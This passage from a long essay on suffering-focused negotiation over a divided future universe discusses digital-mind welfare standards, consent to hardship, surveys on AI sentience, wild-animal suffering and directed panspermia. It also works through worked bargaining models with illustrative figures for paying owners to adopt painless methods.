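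A lot depends on who sits on the committees and what they accept as a need. A committee of builders might approve every application that promises higher output. Reducers would want some of the seats and a rule that applicants must try painless methods first. People who think nothing can compensate for extreme suffering could not accept the compromise as Tomasik describes it, because it allows some painful training. They might accept a version in which no committee could approve anything above a fixed level of severity.

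Tomasik's example also assumes that everyone agrees the robots suffer. If the company believed they felt nothing, it would see no reason to go before an ethics committee.

### Hardship that a mind chooses for itself

Most of these demands need an exception for chosen hardship. A digital person might want to run a painful marathon or grieve for a friend. Strict negative utilitarians count this suffering like any other. Other suffering-focused people care mainly about involuntary suffering, as the Center on Long-Term Risk does, and wouldn't object to the marathon. Even strict negative utilitarians would probably give up little by accepting the exception, because people who can stop whenever they like don't usually choose agony for long.

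It would also be easy to abuse, because an owner who wants victims could build minds that ask for pain and then cite their consent. A reasonable rule would require that the mind can withdraw at any moment and that nobody who benefits from its suffering gave it the wish to suffer.

A person's later self or copies may not share the original wish. Joe Collman, the commenter who questioned Kosoy's denosing procedure, imagined someone who believes that another person deserves to suffer. They make many copies of themselves, and each copy later turns itself into a suffering version of the hated person. The original chose this freely, but the minds that end up suffering are replicas of someone who didn't choose this. A right to withdraw would help as long as it belonged to whoever is suffering at the time.

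### A copy inside someone else's experience

Collman's main objection to denosing was that one person might want to experience another's suffering in full. If Alice wants to experience Bob's suffering, a computer might have to run something equivalent to a suffering Bob. This copy would be part of Alice's experience and also seem to be a person in its own right.

Collman saw a problem with either way of classifying the copy. If it belongs to Alice, the first round of bargaining gives her what she wants, and in the second round the real Bob is horrified but cannot stop it unless she gives way. If the copy counts as a separate participant, it gets the experiences Bob would choose, and Alice's plan fails. In Collman's example, somebody wants to experience Hitler's suffering in full and instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true. Collman also doubted that a rule could just forbid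 such embedding, because an ordinary mind may already consist of smaller parts that have their own experiences.

Kosoy hoped to solve this problem with an unfinished theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy thought a version of it might allow a denosing rule that puts both running other participants' minds and studying their source code "out of scope" for Alice. Almost anything she observed would then count as satisfying her wish to observe Bob suffering, so the bargain would not require creating a suffering Bob. Kosoy said that the smaller parts of a mind are not participants in the bargain, and admitted that the theory still had a larger unsolved problem. Collman then asked about a less direct wish, in which Alice wants to have her experience where there is strong evidence that Bob really is suffering. This wish refers to Bob without mentioning his source code, and might get around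 the rule.

Even if the mathematics worked, Kosoy's answer would protect only participants. Alice could still ask to experience the suffering of a person she had invented. Reducers would do better to apply the welfare standard to any part of what the computer runs for Alice that would count as a mind under that standard, regardless of whose experience it belongs to. Alice could still choose to suffer herself because, unlike the copy of Bob, she can stop when she has had enough.

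### What the public supports

Most evidence about support for these demands comes from the United States. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 65.2% of respondents supported safeguards for research on sentient AI and 57.5% supported welfare standards. Fewer supported banning labour without consent (47.9%) or granting legal rights (37.7%).

Support for the strongest demand is harder to judge. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a representative sample of 1,099 adults favoured a ban on developing sentient AI in late 2024, up from 58% in 2021. These figures leave out people who gave no opinion. Support was 57% in a second sample, which was recruited through the online platform Prolific and was more familiar with AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found much less support.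 In its May 2024 survey, 31% of 825 US adults supported a government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41% opposed it, as did 66% of 582 AI researchers. Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap, which suggests that few people have settled opinions about this.

The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected about half of citizens to favour basic protection from harm ten years after the first digital mind exists, and 30% to favour civil rights as well. One reason they gave for caution was that many people who condemn factory farming still buy its products. Reducers should therefore get specific commitments in writing rather than count on general sympathy.

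### When regions disagree about which systems can suffer

A promise to prevent suffering means little if the two sides disagree about where suffering occurs. Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer", and warns that a system trained to believe it might have rights could be impossible to control. An owner who shared his view could sign an agreement against digital suffering, run any software and honestly believe they had kept their word.

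Reducers can avoid part of this problem by writing a rule that describes the forbidden processes without using the word "suffering". An owner who thinks a training algorithm is harmless can still promise not to use it. This works for algorithms both sides already know about, but for new ones the agreement would need a procedure for deciding which systems it covers.

The systems' own testimony would not be enough. Forethought expects companies to train AIs not to advocate for their own rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. Suleyman has the opposite concern, because the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models' character describes their moral status as deeply uncertain. Either way, the people who train a system influence what it says about itself, and in a distant region those people would work for the system's owner.

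Some laboratories have begun to look for other evidence. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included a model welfare assessment, along with findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare. Such assessments have become routine at the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the one it published in November 2026. They could be a model for a welfare standard, but a developer that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest, as would an owner who certified their own workers.

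AI systems might themselves manage the minds in a region, so it matters how they treat one another. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five leading models in seven settings where they worked with or on other models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subagent that expressed distress and to build protections into its experiments on other models, such as a tool for leaving the interaction. It did more for larger models, for those that expressed more distress and for members of its own model family, and less when helping interfered more with its other aims. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour that looks like concern and could not establish its cause. If future managers behaved the same way, suffering subroutines would fare badly, because they are small and cannot express distress.

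### Requiring proof or protecting every plausible case

Any procedure for deciding which systems count needs a standard of evidence. Suppose each of the builders' regions runs three kinds of system. The figures are invented, but the order roughly follows Caviola and Saad, whose respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience.

| System | Chance that it can suffer | Units of suffering per region if it can | Expected units per region |
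|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of human brains | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Trained workers | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Simple subroutines | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |

The total is 1 unit per region, or 90 for all the builders' regions. If the agreement protects only systems that are at least 99% certain to be able to suffer, it protects none of these, and the expected suffering stays at 90 units. A 65% threshold protects the brain copies and leaves 49.5 units. A 10% threshold also protects the workers and leaves 13.5, and a 1% threshold protects all the systems. These figures assume that protection removes the suffering completely.

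Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it any moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a 20% chance that any digital mind would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. That survey probably over-represented people who take the idea seriously. If confidence followed these forecasts, most people would not give any AI system moral consideration for decades. In the table, a 65% threshold would leave the workers unprotected despite a 20% chance that they suffer 180 units in total.

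Reducers have good reasons to reject a requirement to prove that machines have experiences. There is no accepted test for this, so an owner could always say the proof was incomplete. The owner also controls the systems that investigators would need to examine.

Protecting every plausible case also has problems. At a threshold of 1%, nearly all software might qualify, and at least one of Caviola and Saad's respondents was sympathetic to panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of experience. Reducers could use far-fetched worries to shut down whatever they disliked, and builders who foresaw this would not sign. A graduated rule seems more reasonable. It could require owners to fully protect brain copies and meet a welfare standard for trained workers, but to replace a suspicious subroutine only when the alternative would take a small share of their region's output.

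The probabilities will also change as research advances. Forethought recommends that early decisions about AI rights expire after, say, 20 years or a certain amount of computation, because nobody yet knows enough to make them permanent. In a divided universe, though, builders who had settled their regions would have little reason to renew a rule that restricted them. So reducers should ask for the existing protections to stay in force until both sides agree on a replacement.

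## Decide what to demand for animals and wild nature

Even if every digital mind were safe, an agreement could leave a great deal of suffering in regions with no advanced software. Some builders might want to fill a region with forests, oceans and animals and then leave it alone. On a suffering-focused view, this could be one of the worst ways to use a region, though many people would consider it the most harmless.

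### How most wild animals live and die

Most wild animals die very young, because many species produce far more offspring than can survive. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) gives the example of the bullfrog, which lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. If the number of bullfrogs stays constant, each pair has on average two offspring that survive to breed. So even if a pair breeds only once and lays 6,000 eggs, about 5,998 of the offspring die before breeding. Many die before they can feel anything. But if one in ten lives long enough to feel, there are about 600 such animals for every two that breed, and most of them starve or get eaten.

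The philosopher Oscar Horta, whom Sivula quotes, concludes that most animals' lives "contain little more than suffering". Browning and Veit (2023) disagree in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*. They point out that a young animal may enjoy exploring, eating or the company of others before it dies, and that predators probably kill very young animals quickly.

Someone who gives happiness and suffering similar weight might therefore decide that nature is good on balance. Strict negative utilitarians would not count animals' pleasures, though they should accept that quick deaths involve less suffering than Horta assumes. People who think nothing can compensate for extreme agony would ask whether any animals burn alive in wildfires, as some will in a large enough wilderness.

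Forethought takes a milder view of wilderness. Its 2026 article on moral public goods mentions that people might pool their resources to keep large parts of space as nature preserves. It gives this outcome a value of zero, compared with a negative value for excessive punishment of wrongdoers and a weak positive value for personal consumption. Zero seems right for a preserve of bare rock and gas, and reducers would agree, but a preserve full of animals is very different. Suppose that nine of the builders' 90 regions are wildlife preserves, each with 10 units of suffering instead of the usual 1. Including the animals would raise the builders' total from 81 units to 171.

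Cooperation could make this worse. If the million galaxy owners in that article all value wildlife, their deal could fill a million galaxies with it.

### Terraforming and seeding other planets

Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere and climate until life can survive there. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes how settlers might introduce hardy microbes to Mars, then perhaps plants and eventually animals. Some benefits would come long before animals were introduced. For example, a thicker atmosphere would help shield people from cosmic rays and make them less dependent on pressure suits. Reducers could therefore accept the early stages, as long as the settlers kept control over what lived there.

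Directed panspermia would involve much less control. It means sending microbes to lifeless planets in other solar systems and leaving them to evolve. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that another civilisation might have started life on Earth this way. Sivula describes a modern version, in which lasers push tiny probes towards another star and magnetic or electric sails slow them when they arrive. This would be much cheaper than sending people. The futurologist Sandberg predicts in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that small nations and wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford it.

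Supporters of spreading life often hold some form of biocentrism, the view that life is valuable in itself. Michael Mautner proposes maximising the total amount of life over time, measured in kilograms multiplied by years. Sivula argues more cautiously that if life is valuable and rare, spreading it could do an enormous amount of good, because Earth will remain habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small stars can shine for trillions. Sivula adds that humanity may have to act soon, in case a catastrophe destroys its chance.

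The need for haste is much weaker in a divided universe. People who have already settled many solar systems don't need unattended microbes as insurance against extinction. Those who share Mautner's aim would still want more life, but they might not need animals. Animals make up less than 1% of the mass of life on Earth, so an owner could produce most of that mass with plants and bacteria. The owner would have to tend them, though, because microbes left alone for billions of years might evolve into animals. Mautner also hopes to maximise conscious life, and plants would not satisfy that wish.

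### Whether new ecosystems would contain as much suffering

O'Brien (2022) argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that a seeding mission would probably have negative overall value if it eventually produced animals that can feel. Natural selection tends to create scarcity and conflict, so suffering should be common on the new planet too. O'Brien's second argument does not depend on adding up pleasure and pain. People who create sentient beings owe them a reasonable chance of flourishing, and someone who launches microbes towards another star cannot provide one.

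This second argument could persuade people who think mainly in terms of duties, and would give them a reason never to seed planets in their own regions.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a later paper that builds on this work, gives another reason to expect suffering. Pain steers animals away from injury and disease, and there is some evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. Missing a reward can also be frustrating, while avoiding a punishment is not especially enjoyable. If this is right, evolution would favour pain on almost any planet with animals.

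Nobody can test this, because Earth is the only example. Sivula allows that consciousness, or the amount of suffering in Earth's wildlife, may be an unlucky anomaly. But a large seeding programme could do great harm even if most attempts produced no animals. If people seeded 1,000 planets and animals evolved on one in ten, there would be 100 new worlds of wild animals.

A common objection is that anyone who opposes new ecosystems should also want to destroy the existing ones. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* answers with an analogy: one can condemn people for conceiving a child they intend to abandon and still not want to kill orphans. This answer works for those who think that killing wrongs an animal that wants to live, but not for strict negative utilitarians, who in principle would welcome a painless end to wild animals. They would need practical reasons for leaving Earth's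 wildlife alone, such as avoiding conflict with everyone else.

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia, at least until someone can predict its long-term results. Sandberg explains that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, the view that what matters is how living beings feel. Their agreement is encouraging, but they agreed only to wait, and reducers would want a lasting ban. Sandberg also warns that humanity cannot wait too long.

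### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik describes a conflict over wildlife in which both sides could gain from a compromise. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of taking complete control of the future. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from a fight.

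But the ecologists don't value all animals equally. They may care more about the variety of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could propose removing 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species. Robots or painless simulations could replace some of the others. If the ecologists consider this about 60% as good as victory, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

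Tomasik represents the best available compromises with a curve. If A is the welfarists' score and D is the ecologists' score, then:

D = 100 − A²/100

The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, because the welfarists begin with the animals that matter least to the ecologists. As the welfarists go from 90 points to 100, the ecologists lose 19.

With equal power, both sides start from 50, so Nash bargaining maximises the product of their gains, (A − 50) × (50 − A²/100). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3A² − 100A − 5,000 = 0, so A ≈ 60.8 and D ≈ 63.1.

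If the welfarists have only 20% of the power, they start from 20 and the ecologists from 80. The product becomes (A − 20) × (20 − A²/100), and the same method gives 3A² − 40A − 2,000 = 0. The welfarists then get 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. (In the essay, Tomasik calculates the product only for every second value of A, and arrives at about 34 and 88.)

| Welfarists' share of power | Welfarists' score without a deal | Welfarists' score with a deal | Ecologists' score without a deal | Ecologists' score with a deal |
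|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60.8 | 50 | 63.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 33.3 | 80 | 88.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 21.9 | 90 | 95.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 6.1 | 99 | 99.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the welfarists had 10% of the power, as the reducers do in the worked example, they would more than double their expected score. But if that score measures the percentage of suffering they prevent, 78% of the suffering would remain.

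These results depend on the shape of the curve, which Tomasik chose for illustration. If insects can suffer, they are so numerous that removing those the large animals don't depend on could prevent a great deal of suffering without upsetting the ecologists much. If insects feel nothing, removing them prevents no suffering, and a larger share of the suffering occurs in animals the ecologists want to keep. In the worst case the curve becomes a straight line, D = 100 − A, where one side loses a point for every point the other gains. Welfarists with 20% of the power would then get 20 points with or without a deal.

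### People who want real predators

Substitutes wouldn't satisfy everyone. The environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". For someone with this view, a forest without predation has lost part of what made it worth preserving. Tomasik also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were predators in his woods even if he never saw them, and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties".

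The robots might not satisfy the welfarists either, because robots would probably need to suffer a little to cope with the world. But they wouldn't be eaten alive, and without predators or competition for food, they could manage with simpler minds than real animals have.

Dennett's wish was about particular woods, and many people who want real predators may feel the same about places they know. They might not care about predators on a planet nobody has visited. Hettinger's principle is harder to confine to Earth because it could apply to any ecosystem once it exists, but it does not obviously require anyone to create new ones.

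The two sides want incompatible things for Earth itself, and a commenter on *Stratified Utopia* concluded that somebody must lose in any future. The essay's author had no general solution to conflicts over particular places, and compared them to disputes over holy sites. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

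The commenter is probably right about Earth, but the reducers' loss there could be small compared with what they gain elsewhere. Suppose the ecologists plan to copy Earth's wildlife onto 99 other planets. If the reducers gave up all their claims on Earth in exchange for the ecologists' promise to make no copies, they would prevent 99% of the suffering. The ecologists would keep the original, which most of them probably value far more than any copy.

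The reducers would have to make this offer tactfully. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another. A promise to protect every surviving species on Earth might therefore achieve more than an offer of extra galaxies.

### Animals have no seat in the bargain

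Animals take no part in these negotiations, so in a Nash bargain their suffering counts only if a party with some power cares about it. If welfarists have no power, the best deal for the other parties leaves every ecosystem as it is, however much the animals suffer. But even a small movement can reduce suffering. On Tomasik's curve, welfarists who increase their power from 1% to 10% raise the share of suffering they prevent from about 6% to 22%.

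Tomasik expects that the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering will grow a good deal, so he would be wary of settling early for too little. Supporters of a seeding project, by contrast, would do better to get permission while the movement is still weak.

Animals also depend on their advocates' loyalty. A party that cares about both animals and digital minds might give up protection for wildlife to get stricter rules on simulations. This could be a good trade if it prevents more suffering overall, but the animals cannot object if their advocates have misjudged how much wildlife suffers.

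If animals had their own share of the resources, like the two chickens in the patchwork example, somebody would have to act as their trustee. Wild animals are also so numerous that even a tiny share each could add up to most of the universe, and the builders would never agree to that. And the agreement would have to include animals before they existed, or their share couldn't help those that will evolve on a seeded planet a billion years from now.

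### No new ecosystems

Preventing new ecosystems should be the reducers' first demand. These ecosystems could contain enormous suffering, and preventing them wouldn't require anyone to give up a place they already love. People could also still seed a planet later if they changed their minds, but they may never be able to remove life once it has spread across one.

The reducers would also have allies with different values. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and many scientists want to keep planets untouched so they can search them for native life. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks that even a lifeless planet such as Jupiter deserves respect for what it is. Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, gives less weight to the value of lifeless environments than to the risks of causing suffering or harming native life, but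 also recommends caution.

This coalition might not last. Scientists who only want to protect native life could drop their objection once they were sure a planet had none, and biocentrists may support a pause but not a permanent ban. The reducers should therefore ask for a ban that ends only when someone can show that a new ecosystem would contain very little suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* finds no current evidence that anyone is likely to manage this.

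The ban would need exceptions. Settlers will want gardens, and they may need insects to pollinate their crops. The reducers could allow enclosed habitats where somebody controls which species live there and how many young they have. They should be much stricter about unattended probes, because nobody would be at the destination to keep promises.

### No farming that causes suffering

Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones, as Tomasik (2015) points out in *The importance of wild-animal suffering*, but farming could also spread with space settlement. Greater intelligence would not necessarily stop it. In an essay for CLR, Tomasik observes that many brilliant people eat meat while fully aware of the suffering it causes.

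Farmers want meat, milk and eggs, and the suffering is only a by-product, so this conflict should be easier to resolve than the one over predators. Digital settlers would not need to eat, and for settlers who do, an owner could grow meat from cells or make convincing substitutes from plants. Raising animals for food also takes more crops than feeding people directly, which matters in an enclosed habitat where space is limited.

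Some people will still insist on meat from an animal that has lived. If the agreement banned only farming that causes suffering, they could still raise animals in good conditions and kill them painlessly. Most negative utilitarians could accept this if the animals really didn't suffer, though people who believe animals have a right to life could not. The agreement should also cover fish and invertebrates, because a rule limited to mammals and birds would encourage owners to farm small animals in enormous numbers.

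The reducers should ask for limits on farmed animals' pain, confinement and fear, and for inspectors who can check that the limits are met. Requiring only that the animals survive and grow normally would not be enough, since they can do both while suffering constantly.

### Intervention in existing nature

The most controversial demand is to reduce the suffering of animals already living on Earth. Tomasik argues that humans already change ecosystems in many ways, so the question is often how to intervene, not whether to. Vaccinating wild animals against a painful disease would upset few people, because it leaves the landscape and its species in place. Replacing predators would be much harder to negotiate, and removing whole habitats would probably turn almost everyone against the suffering reducers.

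Even the milder interventions could go wrong. If a vaccine saves thousands of young animals and the food supply stays the same, many of them may starve instead. Also preventing some births might avoid this, but it could affect the species that feed on the young. Tomasik therefore recommends careful study. The reducers could reasonably ask the other parties to fund that research and to permit interventions that succeed in small trials. They could also let the ecologists choose some wild places where nobody intervenes.

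## Work out what the demands cost and what can be offered for them

Builders who promise to use painless methods may have to accept slower training or less realistic simulations. If nobody compensates them, they have little reason to make that promise. The reducers have something to offer because they own ten regions they planned to leave empty.

### Paying owners in stars and planets

Tomasik extends the comparison between suffering subroutines and pollution with an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. The neighbours of a dirty factory can pay it to install a filter, and both sides gain if the filter costs less than clean air is worth to the neighbours. In a divided universe, negative utilitarians would offer owners stars and planets from their own share in return for switching to painless algorithms. They can be generous because they need only enough computing power to work out how to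 reduce suffering, while people with most other values want territory in order to fill it with something.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a vegetarian who pays other people to stop eating meat. The vegetarian thinks the trade improves the world, while the people paid benefit personally. Ord calls this a mixed moral trade. In a pure one, both sides think the world has improved. Paying the builders would be a mixed trade if they only want a larger empire, and a pure one if they want room for more happy people.

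Suppose that using painless methods reduces the value of a region's output to the builders by 2%. Ninety regions run painlessly are then worth as much to them as 88.2 regions run without that restriction. To make up the loss, they need about 1.84 more regions, since 91.84 × 0.98 ≈ 90. If the reducers give them slightly more than this, the builders do better than under a bare division. Total suffering falls from 90 units to 0, and the reducers still own about eight regions.

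The reducers could end up giving up much more. If they hand over all ten regions, the builders' output rises to 98, and the reducers lose nothing they value. Nash bargaining selects this deal. The reducers gain 90 units however many regions they give up, so the product of the two sides' gains is largest when the builders get as much as possible.

Tomasik gives an example of how builders might push for such terms. One party wants only staples, another only paperclips, and staples can be designed with room for paperclips inside. The staple makers can demand a larger share of all resources in return for including some paperclips. Builders who know how to run a region painlessly have the same advantage. The reducers should probably let them have most of the regions, but keep one or two for research and for dealing with kinds of suffering that nobody knew about when the parties signed.

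Since the reducers will give most of their land away, they should claim regions that other people want. Tomasik points out that some owners will need stars for energy and others planets with iron and carbon for building. The reducers need very little of either, so they can offer each owner whatever it lacks.

### How far ten regions will go

If painless methods greatly reduce output, the reducers may run out of regions to trade. Let p be their share of all regions and c the fraction of a region's output lost by running it painlessly. Each region they hand over gives the builders one region's worth of output, which compensates them for running 1/c regions painlessly, including the one they received. Reducers who hand over all their regions can therefore make at most a fraction p/c of all regions painless, or every region if p/c is 1 or more.

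With p = 10% and c = 25%, trading one region to the builders makes four regions painless, so trading ten makes 40 painless. The builders then run all 100 regions, and 60 units of suffering remain.

| Cost of compliance | Suffering left if reducers have 10% of regions | Suffering left if reducers have 1% of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 90 |
| 25% | 60 | 96 |
| 50% | 80 | 98 |
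| 100% | 90 | 99 |

If a region loses 100% of its value to its owner without the suffering, the owner would close one region for each region received, so the reducers might as well keep their own land empty. If it loses 50%, compensating owners with regions leaves 80 units, the same as the blocking right in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. Above 50%, the reducers would prefer the blocking right, but the builders would not, because it takes regions from them without compensation.

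Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, a factory and its neighbours will settle on the same amount of pollution whoever holds the legal right, and the right only determines who pays. This holds for the reducers at a cost of 2%, since the suffering ends either way. It fails at 25%, because the reducers don't have enough to compensate the builders for ending all of it. If the reducers had a right to forbid suffering, they would not trade it for anything, and no suffering would remain, instead of 60 units. But the builders would rather fight than accept this, because their 90 regions would then be worth only 67.5 to them.

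Giving builders more land in return for using painless methods can reduce total suffering even if the methods work badly. Suppose the methods remove only a share s of the suffering in a region, and the reducers give up a fraction c of a region for each region where builders use the methods. Each whole region handed over then adds 1 unit of suffering but leads to the removal of s/c units, so the deal reduces the total whenever s is greater than c. If c is 2%, even methods that removed 5% of the suffering would be worth the land, though the total would fall only from 90 units to about 87.

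### When owners don't fit the model

These results assume that the builders have linear values, that compliance costs the same everywhere, and that suffering is only a by-product.

Builders with other values may ask for less or more. If the alternative to a deal is a fight for everything, builders whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their output value the fight the same as 81 regions for certain. They would accept conditions that reduce the output of their 90 regions by up to 10%, even if they got nothing in return. Tomasik also imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, and who would therefore prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half. Builders like this would value the fight the same as about 94.9 regions for certain. If running regions painlessly reduced output by 2%, they would demand 96.8 regions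 to do it, so the reducers would have to give up 6.8 regions instead of 1.84. If it reduced output by more than 5.1%, the reducers would not have enough regions to get all of the builders' regions run painlessly. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

Other owners already have all the land they want, so the reducers would have to offer them something other than land, as they would with people who love Earth's wildlife.

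Unequal costs help the reducers, provided they can tell which owners have low ones. Suppose the reducers have handed over all ten of their regions, and the builders could go painless at a cost of 1% of output in 40 regions, 10% in another 40 and 50% in the last 20. The average cost is 14.4%, which according to the formula would leave about 31 units of suffering. But the reducers can start with the regions where the cost is lowest. Making the first 80 regions painless takes 4.4 regions' worth of output, and the remaining 5.6 is enough for about 11 more, which leaves only about 9 units of suffering.

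Owners have good reason to exaggerate their costs. Someone who was going to use painless methods anyway may deny it to get paid. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust, because each side has to believe that the other would not have done the same without the deal. Contracts don't help, since nobody can observe what would have happened. Ord thinks the problem is smallest between friends and over short periods, such as a year. A bargain between rivals about the next billion years meets neither condition. If there are many independent builders, the reducers could hold an auction, in which owners who overstate their costs lose the land to others who ask for less. This would not work against a single large builder.

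The formula gives the worst results when owners want the suffering itself. If an owner values a region only for the suffering in it, c is 100% and the reducers gain nothing by paying. But few cruel people are likely to be cruel in everything they do. Someone who planned to use one region in a thousand to torment simulated enemies would lose only about 0.1% of their output by using it for something else they value almost as much, and might agree to a ban in exchange for a little more land. Some reducers would refuse on principle to pay such a person. Payment would also encourage other people to pretend to be cruel, and offering a good price would not be enough to protect the reducers from this kind of extortion.

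### How large the cost is likely to be

Writers on this subject have offered arguments about the size of c but very few figures. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) makes one of the most relevant arguments. It compares two imaginary civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can keep the Locusts from taking nearly everything by copying their strategy. They send out self-replicating probes at almost full speed, and start creating happy people only after the probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

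The probes need an extra instruction to do this. Shulman estimates that it might add a billionth to the data on board and, because data is a small part of a probe's mass, slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. A gap that grows this slowly would be decisive only in an endless race, and this race ends long before then because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach. The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments, but added that the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

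An instruction to avoid painful methods would be just as light, so builders would lose almost nothing by carrying the reducers' conditions. Obeying those conditions could still put them at a disadvantage in the race. The Eudaimonians can put off creating happiness until the race is over, but builders can't put off avoiding painful algorithms, because one that steers a probe or runs a fuel factory does its harm during the race.

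A commenter raised a version of this problem, suggesting that if probes can feel, each one that runs out of energy might experience something like starving to death. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very bad control software would not change the overall balance much. This made the commenter somewhat more optimistic, but it should reassure a negative utilitarian less, because Shulman is weighing the probes' suffering against all the happiness that comes later. Still, if probes do so little computing, replacing painful software with something slower and less painful may require little sacrifice.

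The same commenter worried that people would fill private utopias with cruel entertainment. Shulman expected them to ease their consciences by creating some extra happiness, much as people buy carbon offsets today. Reducers would gain nothing from that, but they would be more interested in his suggestion of "perfect actor" programs that enjoy producing the appearance of pain. If audiences accept these, painless entertainment should require very little sacrifice.

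Selfish owners will adopt painless methods wherever these work just as well, so the suffering left for the reducers will tend to take a lot of resources to remove. In an essay for CLR, Tomasik warns that "profit and power may take precedence over pity". But some owners will cause suffering only because they never checked for it, and they might stop after an inspection that takes few resources.

Competition could make even a small disadvantage serious. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the most competitive strategy might involve a lot of suffering or exploitation. Suppose two rival owners reinvest everything they produce, and one uses painless methods that reduce its growth from 10% per century to 9.8%. After 1,000 centuries, the other owner is about six times as large. The slower growth is ruinous if the larger owner can then invade, but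 only leaves the smaller owner poorer if borders are secure. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, which would make borders fairly safe.

Carlsmith worries most about value systems like those of the Locusts. Agents with such values might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody could persuade them to stop, because this is what they want. A total utilitarian would see the burnt-out galaxy as a terrible waste, but a negative utilitarian would care only whether the machines that burned it had suffered. The reducers might therefore be able to make a deal, offering these agents more territory to burn if they use machines that feel nothing.

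The reducers can also prevent more suffering with the same output if they don't insist on removing all of it everywhere. Suppose that banning extreme suffering takes 1% of a region's output and removes 60% of its suffering, while removing all of it takes 25%. If the reducers use the output of their ten regions for complete removal, 60 units remain, as before. If they first support the ban in all 100 regions, that takes one region's worth of output. The output of the other nine is enough to remove the remaining suffering in 37 or 38 regions, which leaves only 25 units, none of them extreme.

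### Sharing the cost among many owners

The reducers may not have to compensate the builders fully for meeting their demands, because many builders probably have some concern about suffering, though not enough to act on that concern alone.

Suppose each of the 100 regions has a different owner, and each owner values removing the suffering from any region at 0.1% of a region's output. Removing it takes 2% of that region's output, so no owner does it alone. But if all 100 owners bind themselves to do it in their own regions, each gives up 2% and gains 100 × 0.1% = 10%. Twenty owners would be enough to break even. A single owner of all 100 regions with the same mild concern would do nothing, because removing the suffering from each region would still take 2% and be worth only 0.1%. The reducers may therefore be better off facing many small builders than one large one, if something can bind the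 small builders together.

Forethought calls this kind of benefit a moral public good, because it satisfies everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Besides the example of the million galaxy owners, its 2026 article includes a model in which 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally, so that each has $10,000. Each person's utility is:

u = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

Here x is the person's spending on basic needs, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on a good they all value. A dollar spent on simulations is worth five billion times as much to the buyer as a dollar spent on the shared good.

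If people choose separately, each spends $400 on basic needs and the remaining $9,600 on simulations, because after the first $400, another dollar of basics is worth less than the 0.025 that a dollar of simulations gives them. Under a binding agreement, each extra dollar that one person contributes brings in $10 billion from the whole group, which is worth 0.05 to that person. That is more than a dollar of simulations is worth, so everyone spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good. With fewer than five billion people, they would spend nothing on the shared good.

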